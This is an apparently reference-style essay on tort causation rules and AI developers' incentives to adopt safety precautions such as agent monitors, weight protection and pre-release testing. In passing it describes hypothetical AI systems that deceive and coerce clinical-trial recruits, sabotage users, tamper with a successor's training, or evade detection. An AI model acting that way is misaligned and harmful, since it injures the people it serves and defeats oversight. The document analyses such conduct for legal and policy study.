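As Ben-Shahar recounts, the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that an accident always takes two parties. The injurer and the victim are equally necessary to the harm, so causation alone cannot settle who should pay. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi then proposed that courts should treat whoever could have avoided the accident more cheaply as its cause. Landes and Posner (1983), in *Causation in Tort Law*, went further and wrote that an economic analysis of torts could "largely" dispense with causation. They thought that once a court has worked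 out whether a precaution was worth its cost, it learns nothing more by asking what caused the harm, because skipping a worthwhile precaution is itself causing expected harm.

Like the excessive damages that Porat discussed, their view gives nobody a reason to take too much care, even though it would let courts charge careless people for harm they did not do. This assumes that the legal standard is right and everyone knows what it is. Ben-Shahar adds the condition that courts must not raise the standard itself to reflect the extra liability.

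Shavell shows this with a factory whose smoke makes paint peel. The smoke does $100,000 of damage to nearby houses, and the sun does another $80,000. A scrubber that would remove the smoke costs $30,000, so a factory without one is negligent. If a negligent factory must pay for all the peeling paint, it owes $180,000 and will install the scrubber. If it must pay only for the damage from the smoke, it owes $100,000 and will still install the scrubber, so the causation requirement doesn't change its decision.

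That conclusion depends on the homeowners recovering all of the smoke damage. Suppose, in this report's own variation on the example, that they can recover only $20,000 of it, while the other $80,000 still makes the scrubber worth buying. A factory liable only for smoke damage then owes $20,000, which is less than the scrubber costs, so it won't buy it. A factory that must also pay for the sun's damage owes $100,000 and will buy the scrubber. Charging the factory for harm it did not cause makes up for the harm it caused but does not pay for. The $30 million has the same effect on the AI developer. Landes and Posner could treat causation as unimportant because they were considering injurers who pay for all the harm they cause, but it becomes important when damages leave out a catastrophe.

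Broad liability can also lead injurers to take too much care when they are unsure how a court will judge them. Shavell varies his earlier example so that high care costs 5 and leaves a 9% chance of an accident that costs 100, while moderate care costs 3 and leaves a 10% chance. Moderate care is best for society, but courts misjudge care by one level a third of the time and by two levels 5% of the time. An injurer who takes moderate care therefore expects to pay 3.3 in mistaken damages, for a total of 6.3. High care reduces the mistaken damages to 0.45, for a total of 5.45, so the injurer chooses high care. The incentive to take excessive care grows with the amount of harm a court can charge for.

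Doubt about the verdict can also lead a developer to skip a justified precaution. Suppose it thinks that courts will get its case wrong one time in three, whether or not it has the monitor. If it skips the monitor, it expects to pay two thirds of $40 million, or about $27 million. If it buys one for $25 million, it still expects to pay a third of the remaining $30 million, for a total of $35 million, so it will skip the monitor. On these assumptions, which are again this reference's own, the highest price it would pay for the monitor falls from $40 million to less than $17 million. Unlike the injurer in Shavell's example, who can lower the risk of error by spending only 2 more, this developer cannot buy a lower risk. An AI developer has more reason than most to doubt the verdict, because courts have decided so few cases like its own.

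Shavell gives two practical reasons for courts to keep the causation requirement. It limits the excessive care people take for fear of mistaken verdicts, and it reduces the number of lawsuits, which he thinks is probably the more important benefit. Neither reason accounts for catastrophic harm that courts leave out of damages.

Most lawyers would defend the causation requirement on other grounds. Robertson (2009) contrasts Landes and Posner's view with the theory of corrective justice, which holds that tort law exists to put right the wrong one person has done to another. Causation is the "linchpin" of that theory, because a defendant has nothing to put right if the wrong contributed nothing to the loss. *Probabilistic Causation in Efficiency-Based Liability Judgments* argues that economists have never explained the requirement coherently, and that liability judgments lose their meaning when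 reduced to costs and benefits. These objections affect a developer's calculations only indirectly, by suggesting that courts will not readily charge the developer for the $30 million. If so, D is smaller than the standard model assumes.

Shavell has come to think that the causal requirement can weaken deterrence. In *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability under the Negligence Rule*, Shavell (2024) points out that victims may find it hard to prove that an accident would not have happened if the injurer had been careful. He proposes that they should usually have to prove only that it would not have happened if the injurer had not engaged in the activity at all, which is easier. A speeding driver would be liable if the accident would not have happened without the driving, even if the speeding made no difference.

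Under that rule, the clinic patient would have to show only that the developer's agent overwrote the record and that the developer negligently left out the monitor, and no longer that the monitor would have prevented the wrong dose. The same would apply to everyone else the agents injured, so D would equal H in law as well as in the standard model. The developer would then have good reason to buy a $25 million monitor, but it would still save $20 million a year by refusing a $60 million one.

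## What changes when damages cover only the injuries the missing precaution caused?

The developer in the running example buys the $25 million monitor to avoid $40 million in damages, although the monitor would prevent only $10 million of ordinary harm. Damages include the other $30 million because the standard model makes a negligent injurer pay for every injury, even those that due care would not have prevented. But-for causation normally excludes those injuries. If courts apply it exactly, D falls from H ($40 million) to h ($10 million), and the developer will no longer buy the $25 million monitor.

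### The fence that is an inch too low

Grady, in *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence* (1983), and Kahan, in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989), corrected the standard model. Kahan imagines a cricket ground that ought to have a fence 10 feet high. The owner builds one of 9 feet 11 inches, and balls sometimes fly over it and injure people outside. In the standard model, the missing inch makes the owner liable for all of these injuries. Under but-for causation, the owner pays only for injuries from balls that cross between 9 feet 11 inches and 10 feet, because a proper fence would not have stopped the higher ones. Hylton explains in *Causation Theory and Tort Law* (2015) that if the owner lowers the fence further, expected damages rise gradually from zero, without a sudden jump in liability.

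Courts do seem to reason this way. *Wrongfulness as a Necessary Cause of the Losses* (Visscher, 2011) cites *Lineberry v. North Carolina Railway* (1924), in which one boy pushed another under a speeding train. The court did not treat the speeding as a cause, because a train at the proper speed would have hit the boy too. In two other American cases, drivers turned without signalling, but the people they injured would not have seen a signal. Visscher finds the same reasoning in a Dutch case, in which a railway built a transformer station 3.3 metres closer to a hotel than the rules allowed. An appeal court held that the station would have spoiled the view just as much from the permitted distance.

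Economists could overlook the point for a long time because, as Ben-Shahar explains, it doesn't change their predictions if courts make no mistakes and victims recover in full. In the earlier example, the factory installed its scrubber either way. The point matters when damages leave out some of the harm.

### Why partial compensation always reduces care

Visscher works out what happens when victims recover only a share s of their losses. Let C(x) be the cost of care at level x and L(x) the expected harm. Due care, x*, is the level that minimises C(x) + L(x). With exact causation, a negligent injurer expects to spend

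C(x) + s[L(x) − L(x*)].

The subtracted term is the harm that would have happened even with due care. An injurer who takes due care spends only C(x*).

Since sL(x*) is a fixed amount, the best choice for a negligent injurer is the level of care that minimises C(x) + sL(x). Call it x′. It is lower than x*, because the injurer weighs the whole cost of care against only part of the harm. By definition, C(x′) + sL(x′) is less than C(x*) + sL(x*). Subtracting sL(x*) from both sides gives

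C(x′) + s[L(x′) − L(x*)] < C(x*),

so the injurer saves money by being careless, however close s is to 1. Visscher's own formula subtracts L(x*) without the factor s, which makes carelessness look cheaper than it is, but the conclusion holds either way.

The word "always" applies to care that an injurer can adjust by small degrees. The last bit of due care is barely worth its cost, so even a slight shortfall in damages makes it not worth taking for the injurer. A developer either buys a monitor or doesn't, and it will buy one that costs less than s times h. This condition is harder to meet than the one in the standard model, where the developer bought the $8 million monitor if it expected to pay for a little over a fifth of the ordinary harm. With exact causation, it must expect to pay for more than four fifths.

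Visscher draws a similar conclusion about judgment-proof injurers. In the moderate-care example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, an injurer needs assets of just over 20 to have reason to take moderate care under negligence, but more than 60 under strict liability. The negligence figure is lower because moderate care removes the injurer's entire 15% chance of losing everything. If a careless injurer pays only for accidents that moderate care would have prevented, taking that care removes only a 5% chance of losing everything. The injurer then needs more than 60 under either rule, so negligence loses its apparent advantage.

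These results assume a fixed level of activity. Tabbach (2011), in *Causation and Incentives to Choose Levels of Care and Activity*, lets injurers choose both how much to do and how carefully to do it, and finds that the effect of the causation requirement depends on the type of precaution. When the cost of a precaution grows with the amount of activity, the requirement is harmful if courts systematically misjudge the harm. Slight errors in damages do not stop injurers from taking due care if the precaution costs the same at any level of activity.

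An injurer who takes due care pays nothing for the remaining harm, which probably explains why it does more of the activity than is best for society. The more agents a developer runs, the more a fixed-price monitor saves it in damages, so damages can fall a little short without changing its decision about whether to buy the monitor. Some monitors may have a fixed price, since a company can write the software once and use it on every agent. But leaving the catastrophe out of damages removes ten elevenths of the monitor's benefit, which is a large shortfall.

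### Counting the catastrophe may buy no extra care

Exact causation also undermines the main reason to expect negligence law to help with tail risk. In the standard model, a court that counts the catastrophe when judging breach can make the developer buy a $25 million monitor without ever awarding damages for a catastrophe. Under exact causation, the court cannot do this if the developer knows what care the courts require and pays only compensatory damages.

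Let L(x) now stand for ordinary harm only, and T(x) for expected catastrophic harm, which the developer does not pay for. A court that ignores catastrophes requires x°, the level of care that minimises C(x) + L(x), and the developer complies. A court that counts catastrophes requires a higher level, x*, which minimises C(x) + L(x) + T(x). A developer that takes less care than x* then expects to spend C(x) + L(x) − L(x*) on care and damages. Because L(x*) is fixed, this total is lowest at x°, where it is less than C(x*), the cost of complying. The developer therefore takes care x° whether or not the court counts catastrophes.

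Visscher uses the same argument to show that injurers ignore a standard of care that courts have set too high. In the AI case the standard is correct, but a developer that does not pay for catastrophes has no more reason to meet it than to meet one set too high.

Here are the three monitors again, this time with exact causation.

| Yearly cost of the monitor | Courts count the tail risk | Courts ignore the tail risk |
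|---|---|---|
| $8 million | Required, and the developer buys it | Required, and the developer buys it |
| $25 million | Required, but the developer skips it and pays $10 million | Not required, so the developer skips it and owes nothing |
| $60 million | Required, but the developer skips it and pays $10 million | Not required, so the developer skips it and owes nothing |

The developer makes the same purchases in both columns. By skipping the $25 million monitor, it saves $15 million a year, while society loses $85 million. Negligence law now fails at prices from $10 million to $110 million, where the range previously started at $40 million.

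Counting the tail risk makes the developer owe $10 million a year to people whose injuries the monitor would have prevented and who would otherwise recover nothing, but it does not lead the developer to install the monitor. That compensation may still be a good reason to count the risk, particularly for someone who thinks tort law exists to put wrongs right.

The cheap monitor from the earlier example further weakens the incentive to install the full monitor. It costs $3 million and prevents the same $10 million of ordinary harm as the full monitor, but none of the catastrophic harm. Once a developer has installed it, leaving out the full monitor causes no ordinary injury, because the full monitor would not have prevented any of the remaining $30 million of ordinary harm. A court may find the developer careless, but nobody can show that the carelessness hurt them. Switching to the full monitor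 would therefore save the developer only the $3 million cost of the cheap one, so that is the most it would pay, compared with $33 million in the standard model.

The result weakens if the developer is unsure how courts will rule. A court that ignores catastrophes will find the $8 million monitor a close call, since it prevents only $10 million of ordinary harm. If the developer expects to lose 70% of such cases, it will skip the monitor, because its expected damages are only $7 million. A court that also counts the catastrophic risk will compare $8 million with $110 million and have little doubt that the monitor was required. If that raises the chance of losing to 95%, expected damages rise to $9.5 million and the developer buys the monitor. On these figures, which are this reference's own, counting the catastrophe helps to enforce precautions that ordinary harm already justifies. The developer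 still won't buy the $25 million monitor, because even if it were certain to lose, it would owe only $10 million.

### Grady's alternative

Grady studied injurers who are unsure what care courts will require. He assumed that courts correctly identify the best level of care after an accident, when much money depends on it, but that injurers make small errors beforehand, equally likely to be too high or too low. On these assumptions, he found fault with both versions of the negligence rule.

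Suppose the best height for a dam wall is 120 feet. In this invented example, every extra 10 feet costs $10,000 a year. Raising the wall from 110 to 120 feet prevents $12,000 of expected flood damage a year, and raising it from 120 to 130 feet prevents another $8,000.

If a negligent owner must pay for all flood damage, a wall even slightly too low makes the owner liable for floods that no reasonable wall would have held back. Grady predicts that owners will therefore build higher than they think necessary. If damages cover only the floods that a reasonable wall would have stopped, an owner who builds to 110 feet pays $12,000 in damages but saves $10,000 on the wall, for a net loss of $2,000. An owner who builds to 130 feet wastes $10,000. Building too low is the cheaper mistake, so an owner unsure of the right height will aim low. An AI developer has the same reason to take too little care,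 even before considering that courts won't award damages for a catastrophe.

Grady thought that courts do something in between. The victim names a precaution the injurer did not take. The victim wins if that precaution would have prevented this accident and would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, given the care the injurer was actually taking. The precaution need not be the best one. Someone flooded by water that only a 125-foot wall would have stopped can complain that the owner of a 110-foot wall did not build to 125 feet, even though 120 feet would have been enough to avoid liability. The owner of the 110-foot wall is then liable for nearly $20,000 of expected damage and loses nearly $10,000 by building too low. Building too high loses about as much, so an unsure owner has no reason to err in either direction.

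According to Visscher, the legal scholar Stephen Marks proposed a similar comparison in 1994. Under his proposal, courts would ask whether the harm would still have occurred if the injurer had taken some measure that was better for society than its actual care, though not necessarily the best.

If Grady is right about the courts, counting the tail risk can still lead a developer to take some care. Suppose the developer could also have people supervise every agent, at a cost of $105 million a year. Supervision would prevent $30 million of ordinary harm and the same $100 million of expected catastrophic harm as the monitor. It is a worse choice than the $25 million monitor, but the $130 million of harm it would prevent still exceeds its cost. Everyone whose injury supervision would have prevented can therefore sue a developer that did neither, and D rises from $10 million to $30 million. Once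 the developer has the monitor, adding supervision would cost $105 million and prevent only another $20 million of harm, so leaving it out is not careless. The developer will therefore spend $25 million on the monitor to avoid $30 million in damages. If the court ignored catastrophes, it would require neither precaution, and the developer would take neither.

By this reference's calculation, the result in the table holds only if courts compare the developer's conduct solely with the best level of care. Grady offers some evidence that courts do not limit themselves to that comparison. If they did, defendants would routinely argue that the accident would have happened even with the best level of care, but he knew of only one defendant who had tried this, in a swimming pool case, and the court rejected the argument. Still, the patient's lawyers would have to find a precaution that is worth its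 cost because it reduces the risk of catastrophe and that also prevents many ordinary injuries. They would then have to persuade a jury that a careful company might have spent $105 million on it.

### When nobody can tell which injuries the monitor would have prevented

The example so far assumes that courts can separate the $10 million of preventable harm from the other $30 million, but often they can't. If all the injuries look alike, each victim can show only that the monitor would have prevented a quarter of such injuries. A plaintiff must normally prove that carelessness more likely than not caused the injury, so a 25% chance is not enough. Every victim therefore loses, D is zero, and the developer will skip even the $8 million monitor.

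If a monitor would instead prevent $30 million of the $40 million, each victim has a 75% chance of being someone it would have saved. Every victim therefore wins, so D is $40 million and the developer pays for all the ordinary harm, as in the standard model.

Porat describes a hospital unit whose patients have a 30% chance of recovery on average. Doctors who treat them carelessly almost never pay damages, because most of the patients would probably have died or stayed ill anyway. If the average chance were 70%, the doctors would usually pay in full. Porat notes that underpayment and overpayment can cancel out if an injurer faces equal numbers of strong and weak cases and cannot tell them apart beforehand. However, a developer that has tested a monitor will know roughly what proportion of stray agents it stops.

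Shavell's *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (1983) shows that damages in proportion to the probability of causation can lead a party to take care when the more-likely-than-not rule would not. In one example, an accident that costs 1,000 has a 30% chance of happening naturally, and a careless party adds 3 percentage points. Care costs 18 and would cut the party's contribution to 1 point, which saves 20 in expected harm, so care is worthwhile. But half of the accidents the party causes can't be told apart from natural ones, and the probability that it caused any one of these ambiguous accidents is only about 7%. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, the careless party pays only for the other half, or 15 in expectation. That is less than the cost of care, so it doesn't take care. If it also paid about 7% of the loss in every ambiguous case, its expected damages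 would double to 30 and it would take care.

Shavell's example concerns doubt about who caused the accident, but the same method works for doubt about whether a precaution would have prevented it. Each of the developer's victims would recover a quarter of their loss, for a total of $10 million. That is much better than no damages, and the developer would buy the $8 million monitor. It would still refuse the $25 million one, because proportional damages add up to h, the same total they would reach if courts could identify the preventable injuries.

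For the more effective monitor, proportional damages would reduce D from $40 million to $30 million. If that monitor cost $35 million, the developer would buy it under the more-likely-than-not rule but not under the proportional one. Shavell showed that proportional liability gives the right incentives when the injurer pays for every kind of harm it causes. When damages leave out a catastrophe, overcharging for ordinary injuries can be useful, and the more accurate proportional rule removes that overcharge.

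American courts have partly adopted the proportional approach. Porat reports that many of them compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but almost only when the chance was below 50%. Patients with better chances usually still receive full damages. Porat would prefer courts to apply the proportional rule to both groups. But as the table shows, the current mix gives a developer that does not pay for catastrophes better incentives than applying either rule consistently would.

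| How courts treat causation | D if the monitor prevents $10 million of $40 million | D if it prevents $30 million of $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| They can identify each preventable injury | $10 million | $30 million |
| They cannot, and require more than a 50% chance | $0 | $40 million |
| They cannot, and award proportional damages | $10 million | $30 million |
| They cannot, and award proportional damages only below 50% | $10 million | $40 million |

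It is uncertain whether courts would extend this practice from patients to people injured by software. The more-likely-than-not rule also has respectable arguments in its favour. Ben-Shahar cites a 1982 analysis by David Kaye, which found that the rule minimises the total amount of mistaken payment. If there is a 40% chance that a defendant caused a $100 loss, awarding nothing produces an expected error of $40, while awarding $40 produces an expected error of $48, because that award is wrong whether or not the defendant caused the loss. The rule also discourages weak claims and spares courts from estimating exact probabilities. However, Kaye's analysis deliberately leaves out the effect on injurers' behaviour, which is what matters for the monitor.

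### Logs, presumptions and random outcomes

Causation may be easier to prove for software than in medicine. If the developer has kept a full log of the agent's actions, an expert might run the missing monitor on it to see whether the monitor would have halted the agent. But a developer whose monitor would stop only a quarter of stray agents owes $10 million if the logs exist and nothing if they don't, so it has a reason not to keep them. Ben-Shahar describes a proposal by Porat and Alex Stein to address this by making whoever created the uncertainty, or could best have prevented it, liable for injuries whose cause is unclear.

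Existing law sometimes helps the victim in a similar way. *Causation and Incentives in Updating Courts* (Miller 2020) discusses *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi considered acts that are careless because they make a certain type of accident more likely. If such an accident then happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it, and the defendant must produce evidence that it didn't. A developer with no logs would struggle to do that. If every victim benefited from the presumption, D would return to $40 million.

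The developer could reply that a wrong dose at one clinic is not an accident of that type. It could make the same argument under the rule that harm is recoverable only if it results from the risks that made the conduct careless. If the argument succeeded, D could fall to zero even with perfect logs.

In some cases, there may be no fact about whether the missing precaution would have prevented the injury. Miller distinguishes facts that a court could in principle discover, such as whether the wind was too strong for a precaution to work, from outcomes that chance would have settled only if the injurer had taken the precaution. If a monitor relies on an AI model whose answers vary at random, three out of ten runs on the same log might halt the agent. Nobody could then say whether the monitor would have halted the agent on the day, only that it had roughly a 30% chance of doing so. Proportional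 damages seem the natural response, because a court could learn nothing beyond that probability.

### Judging care beforehand and causation afterwards

The developer decides whether to buy the monitor before anyone knows what will go wrong, but the court judges that decision after a particular injury. Hylton argues that this difference can distort incentives. The court should judge carelessness by what the developer could have known beforehand, but it often lacks the information to reconstruct that. The causation test then works like a judgment of carelessness made with hindsight. Hylton thinks this usually leads to too much care, although he writes in *Causation and Care in Tort Law* that it can also lead to too little.

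Courts seem more likely to give tail risk too little weight than too much. By the time the clinic patient sues, the court knows that the catastrophe did not happen. If it judged the monitor with hindsight, it would compare the $25 million cost with a $400,000 injury and conclude that the developer was right to save the money. The tail risk affects the decision on breach only if the court considers the risks as they stood for the developer before the injury.

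Miller thinks courts generally decide first whether the conduct was careless, given the risks at the time, and then ask separately whether it caused the injury. For example, in *New York Central Railroad v. Grimstad* (1920), the court did not question the jury's finding that a barge should have carried lifebuoys. It denied liability because nobody on board would have known how to use one. If Miller is right, a court can count the catastrophe at the breach stage without contradicting the causation test, though that test still limits the developer's damages to $10 million.

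Hylton suggests that proportional liability might work better where courts can hardly reconstruct the earlier decision. He also cites Grady's warning that the cost of administering it may outweigh the benefit.

### Asking whether the activity caused the harm

Shavell's 2024 proposal, which asks only whether the injury would have happened without the activity, would make D equal to H again.

Shavell compares the two tests when some injurers who should pay damages do not. Under the usual test, an injurer takes care if its chance of having to pay exceeds the cost of care divided by the harm that care would prevent. Under the proposed test, the chance only has to exceed the cost of care divided by all the harm the activity causes when the injurer is careless. For the $8 million monitor, the required chance falls from 80% to 20%.

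In Shavell's model, due care never costs more than the compensable harm it prevents, so the usual test always leads the injurer to take due care if enough victims sue and win. The test can fail when the catastrophe that justifies the precaution is left out of damages. For the $25 million monitor, the required chance under the usual test is 250%, so no amount of successful litigation would make the developer buy it. Under Shavell's test, the required chance is 62.5% for that monitor, but 150% for the $60 million monitor, which is still impossible.

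Restoring the liability jump would also restore the excessive caution that Grady expected from unsure injurers. Under Shavell's test, a developer might spend more on preventing ordinary accidents than those accidents justify. Some of that extra spending could also reduce tail risk, but this isn't guaranteed.

A more basic objection is that the test makes people pay for harm that their wrongdoing did not cause. Visscher quotes a Dutch legal adviser, Besier, who thought it would be "preposterous" if someone who hunted without a licence had to pay for every loss caused by a shot from his gun, even if having a licence would not have prevented it. Shavell's test applies to negligence rather than to the lack of a licence, but a speeding driver who would have hit the same pedestrian at a lawful speed could make a similar objection.

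Visscher accepts the comparison with not acting at all when someone should not have been doing the activity in the first place. A person who has never obtained a driving licence should not be driving, and Visscher would hold that person strictly liable for accidents. A driver who left the licence at home can argue that this did not cause the accident. The clinic patient's lawyers could argue that the developer is like the driver who never obtained a licence, because a company without a monitor should not have been running agents on other people's computers.

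## Which precautions is a developer most likely to neglect?

The monitor helps prevent both wrong doses at clinics and nationwide disasters, but many other precautions mainly help prevent one or the other. With exact causation, a developer that omits a precaution pays h in damages, however large t is. A developer trying to keep its costs down will therefore neglect precautions that do little for ordinary victims, even if they matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

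### What each precaution does for ordinary victims

The precautions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, differ greatly in their effects on ordinary harm. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy doesn't cover ordinary harm, so the judgments about it here are this reference's own.

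Some precautions reduce the risk of both smaller and catastrophic harms. Anthropic recommends that developers gather evidence that systems with extensive access to sensitive assets are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. A deceptive model might cheat a customer out of money or tamper with the training of its successor. The cheated customer can sue, so the developer has some reason to deal with deception.

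Other precautions reduce only the tail risk. One is protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. This protection would not have helped the clinic patient, who was injured by an agent that nobody had stolen, so h is close to zero. Thieves might use a stolen model for small frauds as well as weapons, but the fraud victims would struggle to show which model the thieves had used.

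*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that a developer can be negligent if it lets an insider steal a dangerous model, and cites a 2008 Florida case which recognised that whoever keeps anthrax must guard against its theft. But if no ordinary plaintiff can trace an injury to the lack of protection against theft, the developer pays no damages for leaving it out unless a catastrophe happens. The rules that could raise D back to H for the monitor probably would not help here. Read literally, Shavell's 2024 test would let the clinic patient recover because the developer had guarded its weights badly, but a court would probably see no connection between the patient's injury and the poor security.

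Williams and Freund describe how, in February 2026, Anthropic moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop even states from stealing weights, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections. The model would predict this change, but the change is weak evidence for the model because Anthropic gave a different reason, arguing that a company bearing such costs alone would fall behind less careful rivals.

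A few precautions reduce the risk of catastrophe but make some ordinary users worse off. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen for requests that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They sometimes block legitimate researchers, though Anthropic exempts some trusted users. Suppose the classifiers cost $15 million a year, including lost business, and do $2 million of ordinary harm by withholding useful answers, but prevent $100 million of expected catastrophic loss. Society gains $83 million a year. Because the classifiers increase ordinary harm, ordinary claims give the developer no reason to install them. Anthropic uses them anyway, so it must have another motive besides fear of ordinary claims.

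### Two precautions for the same money

Setting the monitor aside, suppose the developer in the running example has $8 million a year to spend on safety. It could require a person to confirm each change before an agent overwrites a record, or better protect its model weights. Either would cost the full $8 million. These figures are also invented.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | h | t | Total expected harm prevented |
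|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming changes | $8 million | $12 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| Protecting weights | $8 million | $1 million | $60 million | $61 million |

With exact causation, confirming changes saves the developer $12 million in damages, while protecting the weights saves it $1 million. The developer will therefore confirm changes, even though protecting the weights would prevent $46 million more in expected harm a year. Doubling the budget would not help, because the developer still would not spend $8 million to avoid $1 million in damages.

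The liability jump solves this problem only if the developer can afford both precautions. In the standard model, courts that count the tail risk would require both, and the developer would rather spend $16 million on them than pay for all $40 million of ordinary harm. If it has only $8 million for precautions, it will be in breach whichever one it chooses. It would owe $28 million if it confirmed changes and $39 million if it protected the weights, so it would again choose to confirm changes.

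A developer's own losses in a catastrophe can reverse the choice. Protecting the weights cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 60 in a million, while confirming changes cuts it by 3 in a million. By this reference's calculation, a developer that would lose more than about $193 billion in a catastrophe does better by protecting its weights than by confirming changes. Anthropic was worth far more than that on its first day of trading, but it might keep much of that value if the public never learned that the attackers had used its stolen model.

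### Making a disaster smaller

A developer that could not pay for all the harm from a catastrophe has less reason to limit that harm than to make the catastrophe less likely. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) illustrates the difference with a ship. Better navigation equipment makes a shipwreck less likely, while lifeboats reduce the number of deaths if one happens. Like lifeboats, early detection of an engineered disease limits the harm once an outbreak has begun. Anthropic plans to write recommendations on early detection for policymakers once its models can replace the scarce experts whom a team would now need to develop new chemical or biological weapons.

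Let s be spending on making the accident less likely and z spending on making it smaller. The chance of an accident is p(s), the loss is L(z), and the injurer has assets A. Under strict liability, an injurer who can pay for the whole loss expects to spend

p(s)L(z) + s + z,

while one who cannot expects to spend

p(s)A + s + z.

In the second expression, z is only a cost, so an injurer that will be bankrupt after the accident anyway will spend nothing on lifeboats. The injurer therefore chooses between spending nothing on them and spending enough to stay solvent. If it stays solvent, it takes the best level of both precautions.

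Suppose a developer with $50 billion faces a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and for now that its victims could collect everything it has. The developer could limit how many of its agents act at once. If the limit shrank the catastrophe to $100 billion, it would prevent $900 million of expected harm a year, but the developer would pay nothing for it because the developer would lose its $50 billion either way. If the limit shrank the catastrophe to $20 billion, the developer could survive. Its expected liability would fall from $50 million to $20 million a year, so it would pay up to $30 million a year for the limit.

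An injurer who skips the lifeboats may spend too much on navigation. Halving the chance of a catastrophe is worth $25 million a year to the developer without the limit, but only $10 million with the limit, which shrinks the loss to $20 billion. Spending $25 million is excessive only compared with the best combination of precautions, because without the limit the catastrophe could still cost $1 trillion and halving its chance is worth $500 million to society. Injurers with few enough assets neglect both precautions. *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* (2006), by the same two economists, adds that injurers may also take excessive care because money they spend on precautions today is money they cannot lose to victims later.

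Dari Mattiacci and de Geest conclude that negligence works better than strict liability here too, because a developer that takes due care is not liable. If a court would find it careless to leave out the limit that shrinks the catastrophe to $100 billion, the developer would pay up to $50 million a year for that limit instead of nothing. Exact causation removed this advantage in the moderate-care example, but it does not on these figures, because the limit would have prevented $900 billion of the loss and the victims could still take everything the developer has. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that, under negligence, the company's lawyers can also tell management that good testing and safeguards offer some protection against insolvency.

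All this depends on victims being able to sue after the catastrophe. A developer that expects no one to sue will value limiting the number of agents at no more than the ordinary harm the limit would prevent.

### Preventing the incidents that give a warning

A near miss is an incident that does limited harm but shows that much greater harm was possible. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The developer learns that the system will deceive people to reach a goal, and probably withdraws and retrains it.

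The developer could prevent those lawsuits more cheaply by having a person approve every message to patients than by correcting the system. Patients would be just as safe, but the system would remain as prone to deceive people elsewhere. Discussing his proposal for punitive damages in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil grants that companies might "iron out all the practically compensable cases without actually solving the catastrophic risk". The concern seems more serious when courts award only compensatory damages, because the developer then saves the same amount in damages whether it corrects the system or only checks its messages.

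Preventing near misses can make a catastrophe more likely, because the developer loses a chance to discover the underlying flaw. Suppose a flawed system has a 10% yearly chance of causing a near miss that leads the developer to correct the flaw, and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The catastrophe will come first about 1% of the time. If a patch prevents nine out of ten near misses but leaves the flaw in place, that rises to about 9%. These figures are this reference's own illustration. The effect matters mainly for flaws that pass from one model to the next, since developers replace their models often.

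Near misses also matter because a court will consider whether a missing precaution left a chance of catastrophe only if someone harmed in a near miss sues. Weil points out that the expectation of such lawsuits could in principle deter developers even if no one ever pays damages. But a developer that has found a cheap way to prevent near misses will no longer expect these lawsuits.

How much this matters depends on whether small and large failures have the same causes, and nobody seems to know how often they do. AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried about very capable systems that either behave well or do serious damage without being caught. Weil answered that even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different one might, so developers would still have a reason to guard against the shared flaw. He accepted that liability would not be enough for disasters without near misses. In an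 online discussion of his proposal, Weil wrote that courts should therefore give heavy weight to how closely the plaintiff's type of injury is linked to the larger risk. For example, the link is weak if halving the expected injuries would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%.

### Testing and disclosure

Testing a model before release is a precaution too, since a developer cannot correct a flaw it does not know about. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for risks and disclosing what they find. A test result can help a plaintiff prove that the product caused an injury, and it can expose the company to punitive damages by showing that the company knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan notes that manufacturers of toxic substances have faced the same incentives, but finds them more worrying in AI because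 society depends so heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

Suppose, again using this reference's own figures, that the developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance its new model has a flaw that makes the $25 million monitor necessary. If the model has the flaw and runs without the monitor, each year it will cause $10 million of ordinary harm and $100 million of expected catastrophic loss that the monitor would have prevented. A test that would reveal the flaw costs $2 million a year. If the developer does not test, it expects to pay $2 million a year in damages. If it tests and finds the flaw, it has to buy the monitor or risk punitive damages for knowingly ignoring the danger. Testing, and buying the monitor when necessary, would cost an average of $7 million a year, so the developer saves $5 million by not testing, while society loses $15 million. The threat of punitive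 damages does not help in this example, because the developer can avoid it by not finding out whether the flaw exists.

A developer can also make evidence scarcer by how it releases a model. If customers use the model on the developer's servers, the developer can log what they do. Publishing the weights for anyone to download gives criminals more opportunity to misuse the model, but makes it harder for victims of a cyberattack to prove that the attackers used it. Ramakrishnan observes that the causation requirement thus rewards the riskier kind of release, although a court is also more likely to find a developer negligent if it chooses that kind without good reason.

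However, a developer can use careful testing to defend itself. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged him and that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Several other families have also alleged rushed testing. Ramakrishnan explains that plaintiffs have good reason to make these allegations, because juries tend to award more when a company's conduct looks worse. A developer that skips tests may therefore have to pay more in damages.

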